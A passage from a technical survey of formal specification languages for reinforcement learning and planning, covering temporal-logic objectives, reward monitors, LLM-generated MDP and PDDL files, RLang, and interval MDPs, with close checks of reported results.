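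Expiry again gives faster policies an advantage. In the PRISM section's example, the agent chooses between pushing and kicking a door. If "eventually" expires with probability e after each failed attempt, pushing satisfies "eventually open" with probability 0.8 / (1 − 0.2(1 − e)), which is the discounted value from that section with γ = 1 − e. At e = 0.3 this is 0.93, less than the 0.95 for a kick, so kicking is the best policy.

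SPECTRL, which Kishor Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps satisfaction probability as its objective but allows only finite tasks. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, summarise its four constructs:

- `achieve b` means reaching a state where b holds.
- `φ ensuring b` means completing φ while staying in states where b holds.
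- `φ1; φ2` means completing φ1 and then φ2.
- `φ1 or φ2` means completing at least one of them.

The coffee task becomes `(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no_vase`. A translator turns this into an abstract graph whose vertices are sets of states. Each edge is a smaller task of reaching one set from another while staying in safe states. A learner can then train one policy per edge. If the policies for fetching and delivering each succeed with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.81.

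That multiplication is correct only if the second rate applies to the states in which the first policy finishes. A policy trained only to reach a region may stop in a corner where the next step is difficult. Options in RLang have this problem too, as the example of the two trees showed.

### Formulas that no amount of data can settle

Satisfaction probability is a difficult objective when an agent has to learn the transition probabilities, because a tiny change in them can move it from 1 to 0. Suppose an agent is in a good state and must satisfy "always good". Each of two actions makes it leave the good state for ever with some small, unknown probability q per step. Always taking an action satisfies the formula with probability 1 if that action's q is 0, but with probability 0 if q is even slightly higher, because the agent will eventually leave.

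A learner cannot tell these cases apart with any finite number of trials. After 1,000 steps without leaving, q could be 0 or 0.001, because a run that long still occurs 37% of the time when q is 0.001. After a million steps, the same doubt would remain about smaller values. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* concludes that no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for this formula within a bounded number of trials. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a sufficiently accurate model always yields a nearly optimal policy.

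"Eventually" has the same weakness. If each attempt reaches the goal with probability q and the agent can try forever, the satisfaction probability is 1 for any positive q and 0 for q = 0.

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin later proved, more generally, that a learner can give this kind of guarantee only for formulas whose truth can always be determined from a history of some fixed length, such as "reach the office within ten steps". Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can give it for safety specifications in general.

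These results require a guarantee that holds for every possible MDP, with a limit on the number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. They also assume that the learner knows only what it samples. An algorithm can still converge eventually, or do well on the tasks people care about, but nobody can say in advance how many samples it will need.

### Discounting, deadlines and prior knowledge

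One reply is to change the objective so that it no longer jumps at q = 0. GLTL does this through expiry, and a deadline does it by cutting the history short. The table compares the results for "always good", with an operator that expires with probability 0.1 per step and with a deadline of 100 steps:

| q | Always, forever | Always, with expiry | Always, for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
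| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.366 |

With expiry, the satisfaction probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q), so an error of 0.001 in the estimate of q changes it by less than 0.01. But an action that is safe forever then has only a slightly higher satisfaction probability than one that fails about once in 1,000 steps, or every 200 seconds for a robot that takes five steps per second. A lower expiry probability would separate the two actions more clearly, but the learner would need a more accurate estimate of q.

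A deadline is easier to explain, and episodes usually have one anyway. But the agent's state then has to include the clock, as it did for the door with a two-step limit.

Another reply keeps the original objective and gives the learner more information. Suppose the author knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If q were positive, 299 steps without leaving would then have a probability below 5%, so the agent could conclude with reasonable confidence that q is 0. With a lower bound of 0.001, it would need 2,995 steps. Knowing which transitions are possible would remove the need for this test. The designer of a grid world has this information, but it usually isn't available for a robot deployed in a kitchen.

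A prior belief about q is weaker knowledge and doesn't remove the problem. If all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, then after 1,000 safe steps the probability of another 1,000 is about 50%, and the probability of staying safe forever is still 0. Hau and Abate use such beliefs to decide where to explore. Their planner tracks the environment state, the belief and the automaton state together. It stops exploring a line of play once the automaton reaches states from which it can no longer accept.

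### Tasks that require counting

A finite reward machine can't express "pick up any number of parcels, then deliver the same number". *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the machine with a specification that can store values. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) was built to check running software. An RML specification rewrites itself after each event, and the remaining specification serves as the memory state. For the parcels, it would store a number, adding 1 for each pickup and subtracting 1 for each delivery.

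The product MDP pairs the environment state with the remaining specification. There can be infinitely many remaining specifications, in which case tabular Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. The experiments avoid this by limiting the count to 10.

In their main test, an agent on a grid reads a number N and must then visit B, C and finally D, with N visits to D. The agent using RML learned the task for every N up to 10. Two versions of an earlier method, counting reward automata, failed above 3 because Donnelly and colleagues had built the automata to accept only numbers up to 3, so the result mostly shows that RML specifications are more convenient to write. For N up to 3, one version of the older method learned faster than RML, because it also learned from the steps that other memory states would have produced.

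A separate test shows that the agent needs to see the memory state. With N fixed at 1, an agent that saw the memory state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes, while an agent with the same rewards but no access to the memory state did not learn the task reliably.

Another of their specifications shows how easily a readable rule can be wrong. The agent sees A some number of times, then B, and should go to C if it saw A fewer than three times and to D otherwise. The printed rule does the reverse, sending the agent to C if the count is above 2.5 and to D otherwise. It still defines a valid reward, and an agent could learn it perfectly.

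Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train a neural network instead of building a machine. The network predicts from the history so far whether the agent will satisfy the specification later, and its internal features serve as the agent's memory. One reason to avoid a machine is how large it can get. Translating an LTL formula into an automaton takes double-exponential time in the worst case. Even with n capped at 15, a finite automaton for doing one errand n times and then another n times has 137 states: 16 for counting the first errand, 120 for the combinations of the two counts, and one for failure.

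On this task, the new method reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and stopped at n = 1 in the other. The best automaton-based agent reached n = 2, and two standard learning algorithms reached about 1. However, the new method also gave extra weight to histories with high rewards, and without that weighting it stopped at n = 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the predictor contributed.

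The theory behind the method assumes that different memory states always have different chances of success. If an agent is carrying either coffee for the office on the left or mail for the office on the right, and either delivery succeeds with probability 0.9, a perfect predictor of success could treat the two situations as identical, although they call for opposite actions. In practice, a simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the network's features more than 99% of the time on two robot tasks. The method still doesn't produce anything like a reward machine that a person could read.

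### Partial credit

Rewards that arrive only when a formula comes true give an agent little guidance. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, let each fact take any value from 0 to 1. "And" becomes the minimum of two values, "always" the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum over time. In Cart-pole, for example, the fact "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 when it tilts to 0.209 radians. If the pole once tilts to 0.1 radians, the value of "always balanced" can't exceed about 0.52 for the rest of the episode.

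Their other Cart-pole formula is F G reach_goal, which they describe as always remaining in the goal position. On a finite history, this formula again reduces to the value of reach_goal at the last step, so an agent that spends most of the episode elsewhere and finishes at the goal gets the full score.

The monitor that computes these values stores running minimums and maximums in registers. As printed, the product MDP pairs the environment state with the monitor's state but leaves out the registers. Two histories can then reach the same pair with different minimums and produce different rewards, so the reward isn't Markov. Adding the registers to the product state would fix this, but they hold real numbers, so the product would generally no longer be finite.

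Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They scored each agent by the share of the task it completed, averaged over training. The graded monitors beat the true-or-false ones in 11 environments, with the largest gap in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link arm (95% against 5%). The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where the true-or-false monitor won by 62% to 59%. Distance to the goal is a poor score in such grids because it ignores obstacles.

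The hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitors in nine of the 12 environments. The scoring may favour the graded monitors over the true-or-false ones, because in Cart-pole, at least, the completion score averages the same two quantities that the graded formula uses.

### Refining a specification after training fails

A logically correct specification can still be hard to learn from. Ambadkar and colleagues give the example of a middle region that an agent must visit on the way to a goal, part of which is a trap with no way out. Their program, AutoSpec, looks for edges of a SPECTRL graph where the trained policy often fails, and tries four kinds of repair in turn:

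1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes from the safe region the places where runs failed.
2. It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
3. It restricts the starting region to states from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another region already in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove for all four repairs that every history that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The detour, for instance, has to stay inside the safe region of the edge it replaces. The reverse doesn't hold, so a refinement may rule out better ways of doing the task. A refinement also preserves any mistake in the original, such as failing to mention the vases.

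In small tests, each designed around one kind of failure, removing a trap from the goal region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, while average training time grew from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that explored all edges at once, several edges had no successes and AutoSpec could not repair them.

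*Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) reuses one SPECTRL specification structure across a family of tasks in which only the regions move, such as stacking blocks at increasing heights. It trains separate policies for a few of the tasks, then fits a rule that turns the network weights for one task into those for the next. On tasks it had not trained on, the method did about six times as well as the earlier method it builds on.

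### Agents that follow new formulas

Ideally, an agent would follow a new formula without any retraining. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, test this with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm tasks. They compare five methods, running each with five random seeds and 100 trials per seed. The table gives results for a grid of letters. The last column is for tasks in which the agent must keep visiting five letters forever and never touch six others:

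| Method | Success, familiar kinds of formula | Success, new kinds | Violations, endless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | – |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 56% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 37% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | – |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 3% |

LTL2Action gives its neural network the whole remaining formula, and the network performs poorly when the formula's structure is unfamiliar. GenZ-LTL, which comes from the same research group as the benchmark, gives its network only the current subgoal and treats safety as a hard constraint. It did best, but its success rate also fell as formulas grew longer and named more regions to avoid. When two robots had to cooperate, which none of the methods had been trained for, its success rate was 69%.

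The endless tasks have no success rate because no finite trial can confirm that an agent will keep visiting a letter forever. Guo and colleagues instead count how often the automaton reaches an accepting state in trials without a violation. For GCRL-LTL, this excludes more than half of the trials, so the count is of little use without the violation rate.

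## Specifications generated by language models from plain text

People who knew the formal language wrote the specifications in the earlier sections. A factory manager who wants a vehicle to cross the shop floor usually doesn't know such a language, and a plain description of the job leaves out much of the information needed to define an MDP. A language model can write the formal version, but the model, the software that reads its output, or a person who checks it still has to fill each gap.

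*Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces a policy from an English description. A language model translates the description into Prolog, a programming language made of logical facts and rules. A generator then explores every state the actions can reach and writes the result as a PRISM model. The model checker Storm computes a policy from this model, and the robot follows it as a table with one action for each state.

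The language model writes the initial state and fixed facts in the first round, the actions in the second and the rewards in the third. Each prompt repeats the description and includes the output so far, which keeps the names consistent. The prompts also contain worked examples and mistakes to avoid. Experts supply the probabilities, because the language model can't infer them, and a person checks the finished Prolog code.

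### One tray of blocks

In the system's main scenario, a person builds pillars from blocks that a robot arm offers on a tray. Each pillar needs a base block, an intermediate block and a top block, in that order. The person takes one block, more often a near one than a far one, and discards the rest. The English instruction is to build the pillars in layers while giving the person as much freedom as possible.

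Suppose there are two pillars, both empty. The Prolog state is `position(1, 0)`, `position(2, 0)`, meaning that pillars 1 and 2 have height 0. The action `bi` offers a base block and an intermediate block, which the person takes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25:

```
0.75: [del(position(Pillar, 0)), add(position(Pillar, 1))]
0.25: [del(position(Pillar, 1)), add(position(Pillar, 2))]
```

The first effect comes from the article, and the second follows the same pattern for the intermediate block. Each effect deletes a pillar's old height and adds the new one. `Pillar` is a variable, so the generator looks for every pillar that fits:

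| Block taken | Pillar that fits | Next heights | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.375 |
| base | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.375 |
| intermediate | none | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |

In PRISM, this becomes a guarded command:

```
[bi] p1=0 & p2=0 -> 0.375:(p1'=1) + 0.375:(p2'=1) + 0.25:true;
```

The generator repeats the process from each new state until it finds no more. Two pillars with four possible heights give 16 states.

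### Rules that the generator adds

The English and the Prolog both leave open what happens when the person takes an intermediate block that fits nowhere. The generator's general rule for such cases is that if an effect would delete a fact that doesn't hold, the whole effect does nothing and the state stays the same. In PPDDL, by contrast, deleting a false fact changes nothing, and the rest of the effect still applies.

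The rule is based on a guess that the person will put aside a block that doesn't fit, after which the robot offers another tray. Placing the first block then takes 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, trays on average. If the person instead put the block back and took the base block, one tray would always be enough. An author can avoid having to guess by adding a precondition that every block on the tray must fit somewhere.

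The rule can also hide mistakes. One language model in the experiments wrote `ball3` instead of `ball3_position`. A deletion with this kind of mistake matches nothing, so the result is a valid model in which the action never works.

The generator's second rule divides an effect's probability equally among the ways of filling in its variables, which gives the two values of 0.375. The rule is fairly harmless here because two pillars of the same height are interchangeable. A person who always built up the nearer pillar first would produce the same sequence of heights, with the pillars labeled differently.

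This random choice matters more when the objects differ. Saccon and colleagues give the example of an action `move_block` whose effect is `add(block(B))`, with two blocks, b1 and b2, among the facts. The generator produces two next states, each with half the probability. In PPDDL, the block would be a parameter of the action, so the robot could choose it. Here, a variable that appears only in an effect is assigned at random. If the robot needs b1 and was meant to choose the block, its probability of success on the first try falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding a third block to the facts would lower it to 0.33, even if the action's text stayed the same.

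### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The language model sorts the rewards into necessary conditions, which are requirements such as keeping the pillars' heights within one block of each other, and sufficient conditions, which are preferences such as offering different blocks. If a step breaks any necessary condition, the reward is a large fixed penalty, −M. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of the bonuses for the sufficient conditions that the step meets.

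Suppose the pillars have heights 1 and 0, and a varied tray earns a bonus of d. If the robot offers a base and an intermediate block, the person takes the intermediate one with probability 0.25 and raises the first pillar to 2, which breaks the layer rule and incurs a penalty of M. The expected reward for that step is 0.75d − 0.25M. Offering two base blocks always gives 0. With M = 100 and d = 1, the robot should offer the two base blocks.

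But the robot may still break a rule that carries a penalty. If the person took the intermediate block only 0.5% of the time, the varied tray would have an expected reward of 0.995 − 0.5, or about 0.5, and the robot would accept the risk. An author who wants a real limit has to set one with the model checker, for example with a query that bounds the probability of breaking the rule.

Combined with the do-nothing rule, the bonus can also lead a policy that maximises total reward to place the useful block far from the person. At heights 0 and 0, an intermediate block is useless but makes the tray varied. If the robot puts the base block in the far position, the person takes it only a quarter of the time, so the robot offers four trays and collects four bonuses on average. With the base block nearer, it collects an average of 1.33. Saccon and colleagues intend the bonus to apply only when every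 block is an admissible choice, which would prevent this, but the language model has to include that test in the reward it writes.

### Results in three scenarios

Saccon and colleagues ran five tests in each of three scenarios: the pillars, a vehicle crossing a factory full of workers, and a robot with two grippers carrying balls between rooms. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed.

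| Scenario | States in the MDP | Tests with errors, GPT-4o | Tests with errors, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars | 17 to 1,024 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Factory vehicle | 35 to 194 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Two grippers | 14 to 2,027 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4o made small errors. In the vehicle test, it added a stray condition, which a person removed after the Prolog interpreter flagged it. The article's results table lists this test as correct. The gripper tests needed three corrections to names and syntax. These are good results, particularly for the grippers, because their prompts contained no examples from the same scenario. Still, a perfect score on 15 tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%.

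Some problems lie in the task descriptions. In the fourth gripper test, the robot has 10 units of energy to deliver four balls, and each move, pick-up or drop uses one unit. If all the balls start in the same room as the robot, it needs 11 units for four pick-ups, four drops and three moves. The task is then impossible, however well the language model translates it. Storm took 0.015 seconds to maximise the probability of success on this model and 2.6 seconds to optimise the reward, as one would expect if it immediately determined that the goal was unreachable. A person who checked the maximum probability as well as the policy would notice the problem.

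Counting states is another easy check. With four heights per pillar, three pillars give 4³ = 64 states and five give 4⁵ = 1,024, which match the reported numbers. The article describes the fourth pillar test as having four block types and two pillars, which should give 5² = 25 states. The reported number is 125, or 5³, so the model had three pillars.

The generator is slow for models of this size. For the five pillars, it took about 20 minutes to build and write out the 1,024 states, and it spent most of that time dividing probabilities. Storm then took less than 20 seconds. In a trial with a real robot arm, four people, two of whom co-wrote the article, each built the three pillars twice and finished every time.

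### One description, two objectives

According to the factory description, the vehicle should cross without an emergency stop and as quickly as possible. The language model turns this into two labels, `doneP` for states where the vehicle has crossed without an emergency stop and `doneR` for states where it has crossed, with or without one. The user chooses whether Storm should maximise the probability of reaching `doneP` or optimise the reward collected on the way to `doneR`.

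The choice greatly affects the results. In the first test, the policy for `doneP` crossed without a stop in every run, while the policy for `doneR` did so in 3.8% of runs. Saccon and colleagues also tested both policies with a fault that causes the wrong action 40% of the time. The first policy's success rate fell to 80%. They write that faults made the second policy worse too, but in their figures its success rate rises in all five tests, from 3.8% to 6.0% in the first. An improvement under faults indicates a problem with the policy itself.

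One explanation is that the vehicle rushes under the `doneR` policy, and the faults sometimes make it wait. A sign error would produce similar results. The printed query minimises reward, and emergency stops have large negative rewards, so the best policy under this query would favour emergency stops unless the software reverses the sign somewhere. In the pillar scenario the reward seems to have worked as intended, since only 26% of the trays in the first test contained duplicates, compared with all of them under the policy that maximised the probability of finishing. Before reusing the system, it is worth checking the signs in the compiled PRISM file.

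A small change in the description can matter just as much. In the first three vehicle tests, waiting slows the vehicle without stopping it. In the fourth, waiting stops the vehicle, so it has to take the risky action `proceed` to leave each of the ten sections. The best policy's success rate dropped from 100% to 1.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 66% in each section.

### Translating English into RLang

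The generator has to supply any details the text omits because Storm needs a complete model, but a translator into RLang can leave them unspecified. It can translate "Don't step in the lava" into an action restriction and "pushing usually opens the door" into an effect.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues planned from the start to translate plain text into RLang, because earlier translators mostly produced a single kind of output, such as a reward function or a temporal-logic formula. Some of them have since helped build such a translator with a language model. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* describes the approach as covering policies, plans, reward functions and transition functions.

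*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* uses only RLang policies and the features they refer to. The prompt to the language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, contains RLang's grammar, annotated example programs and a description of the task. The model returns an RLang policy and Python functions that compute the policy's features from the agent's observations.

Many of the resulting programs parsed correctly but behaved badly. Some agents walked in circles, and others alternated between the same few actions. Kadkol and Wong found these failures by watching each policy run, then described them to the language model in English. The empty-room task needed no corrections, while the longest task, in which the agent must clear a blocked door, unlock it and fetch a box, needed about six.

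Errors in the Python functions can be harder to notice. The article prints two versions of the function that detects a key in front of the agent. One compares the contents of the square with the number that stands for a key, and the other compares them with the word "key". The observations are numbers, so the second version would never detect a key, and it would not raise an error. The second version may be a simplification for the figure, but the RLang policy would look the same with either one.

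Kadkol and Wong tested how much such differences in quality matter by writing three policies by hand for a task with a key, a door and a box. The worst policy could try the door before fetching the key, and a learner that started from its demonstrations levelled off at a return of about 0.1. With the two better policies, the learner started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. On simpler tasks, all three policies led to similar returns within a million steps.

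### Learning what the symbols refer to

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns a reward machine's labelling function from data instead of having a programmer or a language model write it. It trains a classifier on recorded runs in which each state is labelled with the facts that hold there. The agent can then calculate its own rewards for any reward machine that uses those facts by applying the classifier to each new state.

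In one example, the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. The classifier needs to recognise only five properties (three colours and two shapes), and the reward machine's rules combine them. The method can therefore handle tasks that never appear in the recorded runs. When random exploration rarely reaches anything relevant to a task, the method also estimates how promising each state is for each individual fact, and combines these estimates to guide the agent. In tests with an image-based grid and a simulated robot, it learned reliably from limited data, while methods that tried to learn whole instructions at once failed.

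The agent optimises a surrogate task, in which the classifier replaces the true labelling function. If the classifier fails to recognise a blue triangle as a triangle, the agent can finish the example task there and receive the full reward. An average error rate measured on the recorded runs may understate this problem, because training draws the agent towards any state where a labelling error earns reward. The researchers therefore scored the agents with the true labels, which the agents never saw. A user who has no other source of labels can't run that check and would have to watch what the agent does.

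### What parsers and planners catch

Work on PDDL gives a better idea of how often a valid specification describes the wrong task, because the researchers start from correct versions. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the problem file for a given domain. A validator checks the file's form, and a planner tries to solve the problem. If the file fails either test, the language model gets the error report and makes a small repair, up to five times.

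In a delivery task, for example, a generated file might list the package, the truck and the destination but leave out the road between two places. The file parses, but the planner finds no plan, and its report points to the missing road. If the language model adds a road that doesn't exist, the planner finds a plan that uses it and the repairs stop. The same can happen when the language model tries to repair a missing road by adding the wrong one.

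Before any training, 76% of the files written by the language model Llama 3.1-8B parsed, and the planner could solve only 10% of those. Training on correct examples raised these figures to 86% and 80%. Adding the repair loop left them almost unchanged, at 85% and 81%. The loop helped another model, GPT-OSS-20B, more. The share of its files that parsed rose from 67% to 79%, and the planner could solve 38% of those, up from 30%.

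Jiang and colleagues also measure whether the generated file leads to roughly the same plan as the correct one, which is a closer test of whether it describes the right task. They report 81% for Llama with repairs. But they define this figure as a share of all the files, and every correct file in the test set has a plan. The figure therefore shouldn't exceed the share of generated files that both parse and have a plan, which is 0.849 × 0.807, or 69%. They may have used a different denominator, so the 81% is weak evidence that the generated files describe the right tasks.

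Laule and colleagues test meaning more directly by running each plan in a correct simulator. Their system, PDDLCoder, writes both the domain and the problem. The table shows the results for 106 problems with three levels of feedback:

| Feedback available | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Plus parser and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
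| Plus a review of the plan | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

Parser and planner feedback eliminated 14 of the 19 failures in the first two columns, but only five of those 14 cases became working plans. The other nine became plans that fail in the simulator, and neither tool reports an error for these.

A task with coloured rings on pegs accounts for many of these failures. The English description doesn't mention that a ring can't be removed while another is on top of it. Language models often leave this rule out, and the planner then takes rings from the bottom of a stack. For the plan review, a second language model reads the English and the plan but not the PDDL, and can identify such a move as physically impossible. With the review, the success rate on this task rose from 40% to 93%.

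The quality of the review depends on the model that does it. When Gemma 4 31b ran the whole system, it produced plans for 96 of the 106 problems, and 31 of those plans failed in the simulator. The review also didn't help everywhere. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the number of problems solved fell from 17 to 15 out of 20, though this could be chance because each problem was run only once.

A working plan doesn't prove that the specification is right. A PDDL file without the stacking rule still gives a working plan for any problem in which no ring is on top of another, and the mistake appears only when someone reuses the file for a problem with a stack. Laule and colleagues therefore claim only that the plans work, not that the generated PDDL means the same as the original.

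## How the languages treat gaps, conflicts and overlaps

When an author or a language model leaves something out of a specification, the language's rules determine what the file means, so the same omission can be an error in one language and produce a complete task in another. For example, the sentence "push opens the door with probability 0.8" omits what happens with the remaining probability of 0.2. As in the PRISM section, the door starts closed and can also be open or broken. The agent may push it up to twice and stops as soon as it opens.

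### One incomplete sentence in four languages

In PPDDL, the missing 0.2 is the probability that nothing changes. After a failed push, the door is still closed and can be pushed again, so it opens within two pushes with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

PRISM gives no answer, because by default it rejects a command whose probabilities don't add up to 1.

In RDDL, the obvious translation is this rule:

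```
open' = if (push) then Bernoulli(0.8) else open;
```

The other 0.2 makes `open` false. For a closed door this again gives 0.96, but a push at an open door now shuts it one time in five. If the agent pushes a closed door twice, even if the first push opens it, the door ends up open with probability 0.8 in RDDL and 0.96 in PPDDL.

An RDDL author could also use one variable with the values closed, open and broken. For this, pyRDDLGym's language reference lists `Discrete`, whose probabilities should sum to 1, and `UnnormDiscrete`, which accepts weights with any total. If the only positive weight is 0.8 for "open", `UnnormDiscrete` rescales it to 1 and the push always works.

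RLang leaves unknown where the remaining 0.2 goes. If it all goes to "open", the first push always succeeds and the answer is 1. If it all goes to "closed", the answer is 0.96, as in PPDDL. If it all goes to "broken", the second push is useless and the answer is 0.8. Splitting the 0.2 among these states can give any value from 0.8 to 1. Without the broken state, the range would be only 0.96 to 1, so the range depends on the list of possible states as well as the stated probability.

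### A partial specification as a set of MDPs

An RLang program with gaps describes every MDP that agrees with the part it states. For a push at the closed door, the possible rows are all those within these limits that sum to 1:

| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| open | 0.8 | 1 |
| closed | 0 | 0.2 |
| broken | 0 | 0.2 |

An interval MDP has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes one as an uncountable set of MDPs that differ only in their transition functions. Here the set is uncountable because there are infinitely many ways to divide the 0.2.

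Interval MDPs are one kind of robust MDP, a model whose transition function can be any member of a stated set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the other kinds. One limits the total error across a row instead of the error in each entry. Another lists a few complete candidate environments, which would suit an author who knows that the door is one of three models but not which one.

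A policy has a range of values in such a set. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives interval value iteration, an algorithm that computes both ends of the range. For "push twice", the ends are 0.8 and 1.

Intervals also help when approximating a continuous task with finitely many states. Each rounded state stands for many exact states with slightly different probabilities, and an interval can cover all of those probabilities. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses interval MDPs as finite versions of continuous systems.

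### Cautious and optimistic plans

A cautious planner judges each policy by its worst result in the set and picks the policy whose worst result is best. An optimistic planner judges each policy by its best result. Cautious planning changes one part of the usual formula for a state's value:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

Here P ranges over the rows that the specification allows for s and a. The optimistic version replaces the minimum with a maximum. Suilen and colleagues describe the minimum as the move of an opponent, called nature, that picks the probabilities after the agent picks the action.

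For intervals, the minimum is easy to compute. The algorithm gives every next state its lowest probability, then assigns the remainder to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. With one push left after this one, a broken door is worth 0, a closed door 0.8 and an open door 1. The lower limits use up 0.8 of the probability, and the remaining 0.2 all goes to "broken", so the minimum is 0.8. Assigning the remainder to the best states first gives the maximum, which is 1.

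The choice between the two kinds of planning can change what the agent does. Suppose it can also kick the door, as in the PRISM section:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Push first | Kick first | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, as in PPDDL | 0.99 | 0.95 | push |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.95 | kick |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.95 | push |

The cautious agent kicks to avoid a risk that the author may never have had in mind.

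PRISM can answer both kinds of question if the author writes the gap as intervals:

```
[push] d=0 -> [0.8,0.998]:(d'=1)
            + [0.001,0.2]:true
            + [0.001,0.2]:(d'=2);
```

According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, users write `Pmaxmin` to find the best policy under the worst probabilities and `Pmaxmax` to find the best policy under the best ones.

The lower limits are 0.001 instead of 0 because Suilen and colleagues' definition allows an interval to start at 0 only if the transition is impossible. This hardly matters for two pushes, where the worst case rises only from 0.8 to 0.8008, but it matters a great deal over an infinite horizon. If an action has a probability between 0 and 0.2 of permanently leaving a good state, the best-case probability of staying there forever is 1, but raising the lower limit to 0.001 reduces it to 0.

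### When caution goes too far

Worst cases accumulate over a long task. Suppose an RLang program for Lava-Gap predicts each intended move with probability 0.75 and leaves the other 0.25 unknown. To a cautious planner, the unknown part means falling into lava, with a reward of −1. With the discount factor of 0.95, the worst-case return for walking to the goal is:

- 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 from one move away,
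- 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.25, or about 0.11, from two moves away,
- about −0.17 from three moves away.

The agent starts in a corner, eight moves from the goal. If the program also predicts that moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, the cautious plan is to push against the wall forever, for a return of 0. Adding information to the model would fix this better than planning more optimistically. An interval model could set the upper limit on the probability of reaching any non-neighbouring square to 0, so that the agent could land in lava only from a square beside it.

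A learner that treats missing probability as worth 0, like the one in the RLang section, happens to be cautious about the door, because no outcome there is worse than 0. The same rule isn't cautious in Lava-Gap, where lava is worse than 0.

Worst-case planning can also be too cautious when two unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose one lever opens a door with probability x and another opens it with probability 1 − x, and the author knows only that x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An interval MDP treats each lever separately, so in its worst case both probabilities are 0.1. But they must sum to 1, so they can't both be that low, and an agent that flips a coin to choose a lever opens the door with probability 0.5 whatever x is.

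RLang's grammar cannot express such a link. Models that allow links are harder to solve. According to Suilen and colleagues, links between actions in the same state may require a randomized policy, as here, and links between different states can make even evaluating a given policy NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known.

### A variable that nobody mentions

If the room contains a lit candle and no statement about pushing mentions it, the candle stays lit in PPDDL and PRISM. This is usually what the author wants, but if opening the door lets in a draught that can blow the candle out, nothing in the file shows that this effect is missing.

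In RLang, the candle's next state is unknown. Even if the program has a complete rule for the door, which gives a 0.8 probability that it is open, the probability that the door is open and the candle is lit could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

RDDL requires a rule for every state variable, so the author must write `lit' = lit;` to keep the candle's state unchanged. Sanner does the same at the end of the wildfire rule, with the comment "State persists". The line is tedious to write, but it makes a specific claim about the candle that a reader can dispute.

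### Two contradictory effects

If one effect is certain to open a door and another is certain to shut it, RLang and PPDDL both treat the combination as invalid. In software that skipped this check, however, PPDDL's two definitions would give different results. Younes and Littman's function applies joined effects in order, so the last effect would determine whether the door ended up open or shut. Under Younes and colleagues' maximum rule, the door would end up open regardless of the order.

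An RDDL author has to rank the two effects, as with the push and the gust. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024) gives such conflicts as a reason to organise rules by variable instead of by action. An example is two elevators admitting passengers from the same floor.

PRISM prevents some conflicts between modules. A module can't write another module's local variables, and PRISM reports an error if a command that synchronises with another module changes a global variable. Two modules that synchronise therefore can't assign different values to the same door. Two commands in one module can assign it different values, and PRISM treats them as alternatives rather than as a contradiction.

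### Two conditions that hold at once

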